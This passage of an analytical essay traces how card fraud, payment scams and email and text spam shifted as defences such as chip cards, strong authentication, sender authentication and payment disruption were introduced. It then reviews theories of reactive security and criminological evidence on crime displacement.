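Between these dates the path was bumpy. Total losses fell from 2005, rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, then fell again. They peaked at £671.4 million in 2018. (King and UK Finance disagree about the loss rate for 2017. King gives 7.0p per £100, while UK Finance gives 8.3p for 2017 and 7.0p for 2018. Losses rose by 19% in 2018, so UK Finance may have the two years the wrong way round.)

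Card counterfeiting has nearly vanished. UK Finance credits the chip, and thieves who still copy British cards typically use them in countries where terminals still read the magnetic stripe. Fraud with lost and stolen cards, which the PIN was supposed to stop, fell by 61% between 2004 and 2010 but had more than doubled by 2016. King points out that a growing number of payments no longer require a PIN. Banks and shops had partly reopened an entry point because customers liked the convenience. Contactless payments, in which the customer only taps the card or phone, accounted for £46.8 million of British fraud in 2025.

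### How much of the fraud moved

King concluded in 2012 that chips had pushed fraud into online payments and across borders. In Britain, however, annual losses from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by about £150 million between 2004 and 2010, while annual card-not-present losses rose by only about £75 million. Even if the whole increase came from thieves who had given up on shops, it offset only about half of the fall.

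In 2016 card-not-present fraud cost about £280 million more than in 2004. That increase was larger than the combined fall in the other two types, so displacement alone can't explain it. Card spending had also grown. Dividing losses by loss rates suggests that total spending roughly tripled between 2004 and 2025, from about £360 billion to just over £1 trillion. At the 2004 loss rate, fraud in 2025 would have cost nearly £1.5 billion, about two and a half times the actual amount.

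That comparison covers shops and websites together. Online fraud as a share of online spending shows whether online payments became more dangerous, and the best figures for it are American. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, calculated it for debit cards. On the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, remote spending rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. Fraud per $100 of remote spending rose from 14.3 cents in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It kept rising but did not surge, gaining less than 2 cents in the next two years and slightly more than 2 cents in the two after that.

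Remote fraud losses equal the amount spent remotely times the fraud rate, so a rough calculation can separate the effects of the two. Adding up the losses that Hayashi gives for issuers, merchants and cardholders puts the rate at about 14 cents per $100 in 2011 and 21 cents in 2019. If the 2019 rate still held in 2021, remote fraud would have grown from about $0.5 billion to $3.8 billion between 2011 and 2021. At the 2011 rate, it would still have reached $2.5 billion, so growth in spending alone accounts for about 60% of the increase. Displacement from shops would account for roughly another fifth if it caused the whole rise in the rate after 2015.

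This does not show that thieves stayed with in-person fraud, for two reasons. First, as Hayashi explains, American chip cards still had a stripe and often needed no PIN, and in-person fraud on these debit networks kept rising after 2015. Thieves who could still steal in shops had little reason to switch to remote fraud, so this was a weak test of what happens when a safeguard blocks them. (Hayashi also suggests that American companies had better tools against online fraud by 2015 than other countries had when they adopted chips.) Second, King's figures, which include credit cards, show remote fraud rising from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 in the year after the shift, while in-person fraud fell. This suggests some displacement, though one year is limited evidence.

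The clearest displacement happened offline, where fraud moved to cards and countries that had not yet adopted chips. The Netherlands was slow to adopt them because it had so little fraud, and its debit cards did not work online. While its neighbours converted, skimming increased and its debit card fraud rate rose from under 1 cent per €100 in 2005 to over 3 cents in 2009. Canada converted credit cards before debit cards. Debit card fraud there rose from C$104 million in 2008 to C$142 million a year later, then fell to C$119 million as the debit network converted. Thieves also used copied stripes from British cards in countries without chip terminals. The United States' share of cross-border losses on British cards rose from 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010.

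Growth in online shopping can't explain these cases, because the thieves were still using copied magnetic stripes. This kind of displacement faded as more countries converted to chips, which left fewer places to use a copy. British counterfeit losses are now less than a twentieth of their 2004 level. Online fraud lasted because chips had never protected that entry point.

Not every country followed the British pattern. In Australia, total card fraud rose despite the introduction of chips, from 3.8 cents per A$100 in 2010 to 7.5 cents in 2017, by which time 85% of it was card-not-present. The rate had started from a very low level.

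### The second round

The next safeguard was for the online checkout. An early version, 3-D Secure, requires extra proof of identity from the customer, such as a password or one-time code. In 2017 it covered 41% of French card-not-present payments. King reports that fraud on domestic payments made with 3-D Secure cost 6 cents per €100, against 26 cents for all card-not-present payments. The rate for all card-not-present payments had been 36.4 cents in 2015.

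The European Union then required such checks by law. Its rule, called strong customer authentication, requires two independent proofs of identity for many electronic payments, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. For remote payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, so a thief can't reuse it for another purchase. This gives online payments something like the one-time code that the chip produces in a shop.

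The liability rules again encourage adoption. In Europe, a payment company that uses an exemption from the check becomes liable for unauthorised payments. In the United States, where the check is voluntary, the shop generally pays for online fraud unless it used 3-D Secure, in which case the issuer pays. American shops have still been slow to adopt it, even though their losses on the big debit networks rose from 10 cents per $100 in 2011 to 15 cents in 2019. An extra step at checkout can lose a sale, which may cost a shop more than the fraud.

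The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, has the best evidence on the European rule. It covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). For card payments within the area in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the area, it was three times as high by value.

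These comparisons are not controlled, because companies can skip authentication on payments they judge to be safe. That should lower the fraud rate among unauthenticated payments, which makes the lower fraud rate on authenticated card payments more impressive. For bank transfers, the selection is strong enough to reverse the result. Authenticated transfers have more fraud, probably because banks exempt low-risk transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

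In its announcement of the report, EBA (2025) said that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require the check. The baseline is the fraud rate on payments within a single country. The figure is consistent with fraud moving to places without the rule, but other things differ as well. Even authenticated payments to recipients outside the EEA had much more fraud than payments inside it. Among payments leaving the EEA, lack of authentication was associated with a threefold difference in fraud, so it is unlikely to account for a seventeenfold one. Banks may also cooperate less well across borders.

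The EBA and ECB suggest that thieves also exploit the exemptions, by targeting payments likely to qualify for one. They point out that most types of exempt online payment had more fraud than the average card payment, which lost 3.3 cents per €100 in 2024. But that average includes payments in shops, and remote card payments as a whole lost 9.1 cents. Payments that companies exempted after assessing them as low-risk lost about the same, at 8 to 9 cents, while payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement lost 12 to 15 cents. So the evidence that thieves seek out exemptions is mixed and varies by exemption.

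Even with the new rule, online payments still accounted for 83% of European card fraud in 2024, though they made up 28% of the value of card payments.

### Asking the customer for the code

A one-time code protects a payment only while the customer keeps it private. UK Finance reports that British criminals often persuade customers to reveal their codes. They use some codes for single purchases and others to register the victim's card in a digital wallet, an app that lets a phone pay in place of the card. Registering the card is more serious because the criminal's phone can then go on making payments. The weak point is the conversation in which the customer gives the code away, since the bank then checks a genuine code for a genuine card.

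The number of card-not-present fraud cases in Britain rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses barely changed. UK Finance thinks authentication brought the average down. If so, it made each theft less profitable, but more than twice as many cardholders now have to deal with one as in 2016.

Other criminals skip the card and trick the victim into sending a bank transfer, which is called authorised push payment fraud. The victim passes every identity check because they are the real account holder. Across the EEA, transfers by tricked payers made up 65% of the value of bank transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, so losses from tricked payers rose by roughly €500 million.

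European card fraud rose by 4% that year, so the extra transfer fraud can't simply have moved over from cards, although it looks that way and EBA describes it as fraudsters adapting. In Britain, losses from unauthorised payments of all kinds fell by £80 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses from payments people were tricked into making rose by £156 million to £576 million. At most about half of that increase could be money that thieves would once have taken through unauthorised payments.

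The types of trick have also changed. In some frauds, the victim means to pay a real person or company, such as a solicitor, but the criminal substitutes another account. Banks can now check whether the name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. Losses from these frauds fell by about £21 million in 2025. In others, the victim knowingly pays the criminal for an investment or product that does not exist, so the name matches and the check doesn't trigger a warning. Losses from these rose by about £113 million, partly because of late reporting, since victims can take years to realise that an investment was fake.

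### Making banks repay tricked customers

Victims of unauthorised card fraud in Britain almost always get their money back, but victims who made the payment themselves had weaker protection. In October 2024 the payments regulator began requiring banks and other payment companies to reimburse many of them. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that sent up to £85,000 to another British account, if they claim within 13 months.

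In the rule's first 15 months, companies repaid 89% of the losses it covered, according to regulator figures quoted by UK Finance. The rule doesn't cover many losses, for example those where the money went abroad. Companies returned 61% of all the money that British victims lost in this way in 2025, compared with 62% in 2023, when the rule did not yet exist but many banks followed a voluntary code. So the rule has so far made less difference to victims as a group than one might expect from the 89% figure.

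The rule has not yet reduced the fraud either. Losses rose by 19% in 2025, the rule's first full year. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that they rose another 22% year on year in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2%. Companies returned 65% of the money that tricked payers lost. It's early to judge, and nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

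The reimbursement rule will probably work more slowly than the liability shift. A shop could escape the cost of counterfeit fraud by buying a machine that was already on sale and worked, but banks have no equivalent for investment scams. They can delay payments, question customers and look for the accounts that receive stolen money, but if a customer still insists on paying, the bank will usually have to reimburse the loss. In the earlier formula, the rule raised s for banks, but the fraction of fraud they can stop at a reasonable cost may be small. Losses were already falling where banks did have a suitable tool, the check on the payee's name.

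UK Finance argues that technology and phone companies should help to pay, because 66% of the cases in 2025 began online and 17% over phone networks. It represents the banks, which want to share the cost. The figures are also based on what victims told their banks, and the online cases tend to be small, making up only 32% of losses. But the argument follows the same reasoning as the liability shift. The shift put the cost on shops because only they could replace their terminals, and similarly, a bank can't take down a fraudulent advert on somebody else's website.

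Most of Europe still leaves this cost with customers, who bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for card payments. The EBA and ECB think one reason may be that some countries treat any payment that passed strong authentication as one the customer authorised. If so, a check meant to protect customers can make it harder for them to get their money back when a thief tricks them into passing it.

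## Spam in email and text messages

Spam, or unwanted mail sent in bulk, thrived in the 1990s because sending a message cost almost nothing and mail servers often could not identify the sender. Mail providers blocked one way of sending spam after another, and spammers kept finding new ones, but filters on incoming mail eventually kept most spam away from readers.

### A protocol without proof of identity

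Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending server gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, then hands over the message. The message has its own "From" line, which is the sender address the recipient sees. The two sender addresses are like the return address on an envelope and the letterhead on the letter inside, and they need not match. The original protocol could not check either address, so any server could send mail under anyone's name. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) dates the extension that added authentication to 1999. The extension mainly let a server check its own users, so the next server to receive the message still had little proof of who sent it.

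Early mail servers also forwarded messages for strangers. Many computers had no constant connection to each other, so mail often travelled through several machines, and administrators trusted one another enough to forward whatever arrived.

Few people sent spam at first. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, traces the first known case to 1978, when a computer company advertised a new system to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the internet's precursor. In 1994, two lawyers advertised their immigration services to some 6,000 groups on Usenet, a system of online forums. According to Josephsen's *homeless vikings*, a 2006 history of the fight against spam, the first commercial spamming software appeared in 1995. A year later, buyers could choose from four more packages and get lists of millions of addresses.

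### Blocking the senders

At first, complaining to a spammer's internet provider usually got quick results. Administrators also began to reject mail based on the sender's address. Spammers responded by forging addresses and, by 1996, sending mail through other people's servers. In 1997 administrators coined the term "open relay" for a server that would forward mail from anyone to anyone.

The first real-time blocklists appeared the same year. A blocklist contains the IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) of known spam sources, and a receiving server can check it before accepting a message. Blocklists worked well against relays, which tended to keep the same address.

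*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011), a study of the business behind spam, explains that blocklists and the campaign to close open machines pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge. In 2006 the security company IronPort counted 55 billion spam messages a day and found that 80% of spam came from such computers. A newly infected home computer has no record of sending spam, so a blocklist can include it only after it has started.

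Some mail servers used greylisting, which rejects the first message from an unfamiliar and dubious source but accepts a second attempt. Ordinary mail servers resend a rejected message, but spammers were in a hurry and rarely did. Ferrara reports that greylisting reduced early spam, though Josephsen adds that it caused havoc for legitimate servers that did not follow the mail standards.

Spammers also began hijacking blocks of IP addresses, often for 15 minutes or less, so that their mail came from addresses not yet on any blocklist. Josephsen thought this might make blocklists useless and concluded that filtering mail by its source probably had no future.

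Blocklists, or at least those that covered web domains, were probably still hindering the operators of the Rustock botnet in 2010. That year the operators sent out millions of links to meaningless web domains, in what Levchenko and colleagues describe as a campaign to poison blocklists. They would have had little reason to do this if the lists no longer affected them.

### Filtering by content

Other defenders filtered messages by their content rather than their source. The first content filters searched for fixed phrases, which was enough while a few known people sent most of the spam. Around the year 2000, spammers began to misspell words, put spaces between letters and hide text in the formatting.

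The next filters computed a fingerprint of each message and compared it with a shared database of known spam. Spammers added random text to change the fingerprints and reported legitimate messages as spam to pollute the database.

In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published "A Plan for Spam", an essay that popularised a more flexible method. Researchers had tried earlier versions, but Graham's less rigorous one worked much better. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word occurs in messages that people have marked as spam and how often it occurs in legitimate mail. It then combines the evidence from the words in a new message:

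odds of spam = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

Here r is the share of spam that contains a word, divided by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a new message contains three words that the filter knows. The numbers are invented:

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| tablets | 20% | 1% | 20 |
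| discount | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

The odds are 20 × 6 × 0.1 = 12 to 1, which is a 92% chance of spam. (The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if the words occurred independently, which they don't.)

Suppose the spammer writes "tab1ets" instead. The word is new to the filter, so it counts as neutral, with r = 1. The odds drop to 0.6 to 1, or about 38%, and the message probably gets through. But people mark the message as spam, and soon "tab1ets" appears in 5% of spam and only 0.05% of legitimate mail. Its ratio is now 100, so the odds are 60 to 1 and the chance of spam is 98%, which makes the message easier to catch than it was with the correct spelling.

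A Bayesian filter is still a reactive patch, but users' reports continually retrain it on new spam. Spammers evaded these filters at least partly by putting advertisements in images, which left few words for the filters to count, although Josephsen wrote in December 2006 that spammers had found no way around them in four years. One message that Levchenko and colleagues traced in October 2010 contained a picture of pills and their prices that linked to an online pharmacy. Researchers responded to image spam with programs that examine the images.

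Large providers now combine many such methods and keep the details secret. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. (Phishing messages impersonate someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money.) Those figures imply that up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day still arrive. They come from Google itself, and a provider can't count spam that nobody recognises. Even so, they suggest that spammers gained little in the end from changing routes many times, because mail from a relay, an infected computer or a hijacked address still has to pass the recipient's filter.

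### What sender authentication proves

Filters have more trouble with a message that looks exactly like ordinary mail from someone the reader trusts. In a 2006 Indiana University experiment that Ferrara describes, a phishing message obtained login details from 16% of its targets when it came from an unknown sender and from 72% when it seemed to come from a friend.

Three standards for sender authentication deal with part of this problem. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, explains how they fit together:

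| Standard | What it verifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain in the envelope address allows this server to send its mail | The visible "From" line can name a different domain |
| DKIM | The message has a valid signature from some domain | The signing domain need not match the "From" line |
| DMARC | The "From" domain matches a domain that SPF or DKIM has verified | The owner of that domain may be a spammer |

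A message passes DMARC if it passes either SPF or DKIM with a matching domain. The domain's owner can publish a policy asking receivers to take no action on messages that fail, treat them as spam, or reject them.

If a bank sets its DMARC policy to "reject", criminals can no longer easily send mail from the bank's exact address. They can still register a similar-looking domain, set up all three standards for it and pass every check. They can also break into a real account and send from there.

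Cloudflare, which sells email security, reports that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication checks. In a separate Cloudflare analysis of 450 million emails, 46% failed DMARC, an authentication check, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*. The two samples may not be comparable, but neither figure supports treating a pass as good evidence of an honest sender.

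SPF also broke some mail forwarding, because a forwarded message arrives from a server that isn't on the original domain's list. Adoption was slow. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of 12 million domains, found SPF on 56.5% of them. Some of these domains have no server for incoming mail, and about half of those use SPF to declare that nobody may send mail in their name. This is sensible, since anyone could otherwise impersonate an unused domain.

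### Rules for bulk senders

Domain owners had limited reason to adopt authentication while their mail arrived without it. The large mail providers changed that by not delivering unauthenticated mail, much as the card networks had penalized merchants without chip terminals.

Google began in 2022 by requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75%. Stricter rules for bulk senders followed in February 2024, and Yahoo supported the same changes. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. Such senders must:

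- set up both SPF and DKIM, and make the "From" domain match at least one of them
- publish a DMARC policy, though a policy of doing nothing is enough
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%

Google counts all mail from a domain and its subdomains together, and a sender that reaches the limit once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google enforced its rules gradually at first and became stricter in November 2025, with more temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, messages that break these rules go to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject them if the sender does not fix the problem.

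Google later said that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. These figures are secondhand, from Forbes and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC in the first 60 days of 2024.

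This shows that senders obeyed the rules, but not that spam fell. The number of unauthenticated messages drops whether a legitimate shop or a spammer sets up DKIM. A better measure is how much abuse people notice. Google says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But it credits new security features it launched over the year, so the sender rules may account for only some of the drop.

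The complaint limit may matter more than the authentication rules alone. Once senders have to authenticate their domain, complaints about its mail count against it, whichever server sent the mail and however the spammer worded it. The spammer can cheaply buy another domain, but a new domain starts without a good reputation.

### Following the money

Much spam exists to sell something, so defenders could also disrupt the sales. By 2010 most of these spammers worked on commission, typically 30 to 50% of each sale, for "affiliate programmes" that ran online shops, took payments and arranged deliveries. Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of this business would be hardest to replace.

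Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, using outside data feeds and botnet software that they ran under their own control. Their crawlers visited domains that accounted for 98% of the links. They then focused on shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, which they traced to 45 affiliate programmes.

To find the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a new card each time. The card network authorised 76 of the payments, 56 of those settled, and 49 of the settled orders arrived. The payment records showed which bank received the money for each shop.

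One purchase from an online pharmacy involved six countries. A Russian registrar sold the pharmacy's domain name. The server that directed visitors to the site was in China, the website was in Brazil and the payment page was in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India ten days later.

| Resource | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
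| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers, some charging $30 a month |
| Banks | Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

The 95% figure is extrapolated from 76 authorised payments, which went through only 13 banks (or 14, since the paper's text and table disagree). The researchers assumed that all the shops in an affiliate programme used the same bank, which their purchases supported with two exceptions, and weighted each programme by its share of the spam. They kept buying for four more months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank outside the original group appeared.

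The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to the banks that spammers used. A few test purchases could update the list of those banks faster than a spammer could open a new account.

### Cutting off the payments

Card networks and brand owners soon tried a different version of this idea. A brand owner made a test purchase from a shop selling counterfeits and complained to the card network. The network then identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face fines. Visa also tightened its rules for high-risk online sellers in June 2011.

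McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. They placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes over more than two years and obtained data on about 170 complaints. Whenever a programme stopped using a merchant account, which is the account through which a shop takes card payments, they checked what happened to their next purchase:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
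|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No more successful purchases | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

After complaints, most pharmacies moved to another bank, and few stopped selling. This displacement was expensive because payment companies commonly held 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months as security, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit this money, often more than $1 million. Sellers of counterfeit software were more likely to disappear altogether, though this finding is based on only 16 accounts.

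In November 2011 a large software company began to complain about every programme selling counterfeit software, and about each new bank account those programmes opened. One member of a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the business, and a week later that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because it was so thorough. Even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept a programme whose account would soon bring another complaint.

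Two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products and selling counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so the switch protected the programmes unless another software company complained too.

The pharmacies had more money and more ways to adapt. Some phoned new customers or demanded identity documents to screen out the investigators' test purchases. This also drove away real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised their payments with wrong category codes. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for groceries. Counterfeit software programmes that turned from cards to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

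Payment pressure works across many channels because a seller who switches from email to search results or social media still needs a bank. It does much less against phishing, because the criminal wants a password and has no merchant account to lose. McCoy and colleagues tracked sales and accounts, so their study can't show how much total spam volume fell.

### Texts that bypass the carrier

Email filters work because every message has to pass through the recipient's provider. Mobile carriers can filter text messages in a similar way, but an "SMS blaster" avoids their networks. It is a portable radio device that imitates a mobile phone mast and sends texts straight to nearby phones.

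Blasters exploit a weakness much like the one in SMTP. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025) explains that phones do not authenticate a base station when they first connect to it, so a fake station with a stronger signal than the real masts can get phones to connect to it instead. It can also force a phone onto an older type of network, such as 2G, where weaker cryptography lets it deliver fake texts. These texts do not pass through the carrier's filters.

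By June 2025, scammers in Britain had used an SMS blaster to send thousands of texts, according to a police warning reported in the Guardian. *Devilray* (2026), a paper on detecting fake base stations, cites the report.

Canada's first known SMS blaster case began with a tip from a security company in November 2025. Fanfair's *Unprecedented SMS Blaster Arrests*, an article for the Toronto police, describes how the operators drove blasters around the Greater Toronto Area and sent texts with links to fake websites. On 31 March 2026, police searched homes in Markham and Hamilton, arrested two men and seized several blasters. A third man turned himself in on 21 April. The three face 44 charges.

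Reports conflict about how many people the blasters affected. The headline of Global News' *Toronto police make arrests in text-message cyberattack, 13M disruptions reported* (2026) is correct, but its video title says "13M affected", which sounds like 13 million people. The police said that tens of thousands of devices had connected to the blaster over several months, and separately counted more than 13 million network disruptions, in which a device could not properly connect to a real mast. One phone can account for many disruptions, so the figure is not a count of victims or texts. The disruptions were dangerous in themselves, because a phone that can't reach a real mast may be unable to call emergency services.

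Nothing in the Toronto case shows that the suspects took up blasters because filters had blocked their email or ordinary texts. Unlike email spam, blasters require someone to take equipment close to the victims, which limits how many phones it can reach and gives police a device to find.

Many Android phones have a setting that turns off 2G, which stops a blaster from forcing the phone onto that network. But the owner has to know about the setting, and the phone may lose service in places that have only 2G. Even with 2G off, a fake base station can still cut a phone off from the real network, and 3G has weak cryptography too. *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* argues that phones need to authenticate base stations when they connect, which even 5G phones do not yet do.

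## When fixing what was attacked is enough

Spam filters began as patches and became effective because they kept learning from new spam. Other defenders may be able to work this way too. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) questions the standard advice to company security chiefs to find weaknesses before attackers do. It proves that a defender who starts out knowing nothing about a system, and reinforces only what attackers have already used, can eventually do nearly as well as someone who studied the whole system and made the best possible fixed plan. The proof relies on conditions that fit spam much better than they fit the most serious kinds of AI misuse.

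### A defender who starts with an empty map

Barth and colleagues represent a system as a map. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each arrow is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack follows the arrows from a starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at each state on the way.

The defender has a budget B to divide among the arrows. Spending an amount d on an arrow makes the attacker pay d/w to use it, where w is the arrow's "attack surface", a measure of how hard that step is to defend. No amount of money closes an arrow completely. Each round goes like this:

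1. The defender divides the budget.
2. The attacker, who can see the division, picks a path.
3. The defender learns which arrows the attacker used.
4. The attacker collects the rewards and pays the costs.

The defender can spend only on arrows that an attacker has already used. Each of these gets a weight

weight = (1/β)^(n/w)

where n is the number of times attackers have used the arrow and β is a number between 0 and 1. The defender then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose β is ½ and every w is 1, so each attack doubles an arrow's weight. If attackers have used a web form once and a mail server once, each gets half the budget. After two more attacks on the web form, the weights are 8 and 2, so the form gets 80%. Over time the defender moves β towards 1, which makes the response to each new attack gentler.

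The theorem compares this defender with one who had the whole map and chose the best division for the attacks that actually came, but could never change it. After T rounds, the attacker's average profit per round is higher against the reactive defender by at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + v)/T

where E is the number of arrows and v is the average of 1/w. With 1,000 arrows and every w equal to 1, the gap is at most about 27% of the budget after 100 rounds and about 2% after 10,000. The size of the map matters surprisingly little. Doubling it to 2,000 arrows raises the limit by only about a twentieth, because E appears inside a logarithm. But the theorem only limits the gap between the two defenders. If the budget is too small for the map, the best fixed plan may be poor, and a defender who nearly matches it will do poorly too.

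Reacting to attacks can also work better than planning ahead when the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose an attacker can reach any of 20 equally accessible databases, and only one holds anything worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which one it is has to spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker 20 times the return they would get against a planner who knew. A reactive defender learns which database is valuable by watching where the attacks go.

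This supports defenders who learn from attacks, but it doesn't justify patching in itself. Barth and colleagues deliberately leave out the patch-by-patch contest between attacker and defender, and think "myopic bug chasing" is probably ineffective. Their defender remembers every past attack and gradually shifts money and staff. A Bayesian spam filter is fairly close to that, but the Port Authority's block on one way of dialling abroad is not.

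The number of rounds is a more serious limitation. For an attacker who cares about return on money spent, the theorem gives the number of rounds that is enough to bring that return within a chosen margin of the benchmark. With 1,000 arrows, a margin of 10% and a single entry point with w equal to 1, that number is about 70,000. It grows with the square of the entry points' combined attack surface, so for ten such entry points it is about 7 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real defender may do well much sooner. A mail provider sees that many attacks in minutes, but hardly any other defender does.

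### Waiting can be rational

Barth's defender reacts because it lacks information. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue in *The Iterated Weakest Link* that a company might also do better to wait even if it could afford more protection on the first day. Their defender faces 25 possible threats and knows what each would cost to block, but has only a rough idea of what each would cost an attacker to carry out. The attacker knows the exact costs, picks the cheapest unblocked threat, and attacks only if doing so is profitable.

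In their worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and each attack costs the owner $25,000. The owner expects the cheapest threat to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The table shows the owner's best strategy with a single chance to buy defences, and with further chances after each attack:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Single chance: defences bought | Single chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
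|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Low (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

An owner who knows all the costs blocks 11 threats, presumably because the twelfth would cost an attacker $26,000, more than they could gain. With low uncertainty, an owner who can react later buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks. But the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%, because less is spent on threats that never materialise.

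The rows for high uncertainty are more surprising. An owner with only one chance to buy protection buys none, since the money would probably go to the wrong places, but an owner who can fix things later finds some protection worth buying now. So a developer who can repair a product after launch may have more reason to protect it beforehand.

When uncertainty is moderate and the owner faces large costs that can't be recovered, it is better to build more protection at the start than to fix only what was attacked, because adding it later is expensive, as it was for the telephone network.

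Böhme and Moore assume that an attacker who finds one way blocked will try the next cheapest if it is profitable. Their example is British card fraud, although the growth of online shopping explains much of what happened there. They count only the system owner's losses, and acknowledge that a policy that suits the owner can be bad for the public, which may justify regulation. A bank that repays its customers bears most of the damage from waiting to be attacked, while a company whose product helps a criminal rob somebody else may bear very little.

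### Do blocked offenders go elsewhere?

Criminologists have been measuring displacement for decades, mostly for burglary, car crime and other offences in streets and buildings. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by improving locks or lighting. Displacement was the exception. About as often, crime also fell among people or places that the project had not covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down the results by what the offenders might have changed:

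| What might change | Times checked | Displacement seen | Benefit spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The overall tie comes from the first row. When researchers looked at nearby places, benefits spread more often than crime moved, but for every other kind of change, displacement was more common. A thief who switches from shops to websites has changed target or tactic rather than location. In those two rows combined, researchers found displacement in 29% of checks and a spread of benefits in 19%. That is less reassuring than the overall figure, but most checks still found no displacement.

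These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. Reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the results as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could estimate the size of the effect for only 13 studies, in which less crime moved nearby, on average, than was prevented. Some displacement also goes unmeasured, because offenders may move to another police district or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. The Center cites internet fraud as an example of a crime that is harder to detect.

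Benefits can spread because offenders don't know exactly where a project ends. They may overestimate the risk in the next street, or decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the trouble. In Britain, researchers checked 383 zones around areas covered by the New Deal for Communities, a large regeneration programme. Crime fell in step with the programme in 23% of the zones and appeared to have moved into only 2%. Later reviews of policing in crime hot spots also found that nearby areas tend to benefit slightly.

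According to the guide, displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, already know of other targets, and are close to them. Professional thieves are more likely to move than opportunistic ones. Online, the next target can be very close, and one skilled person can sell a new method to thousands of others who couldn't have found it themselves. Findings about burglars may therefore understate how readily online abuse moves.

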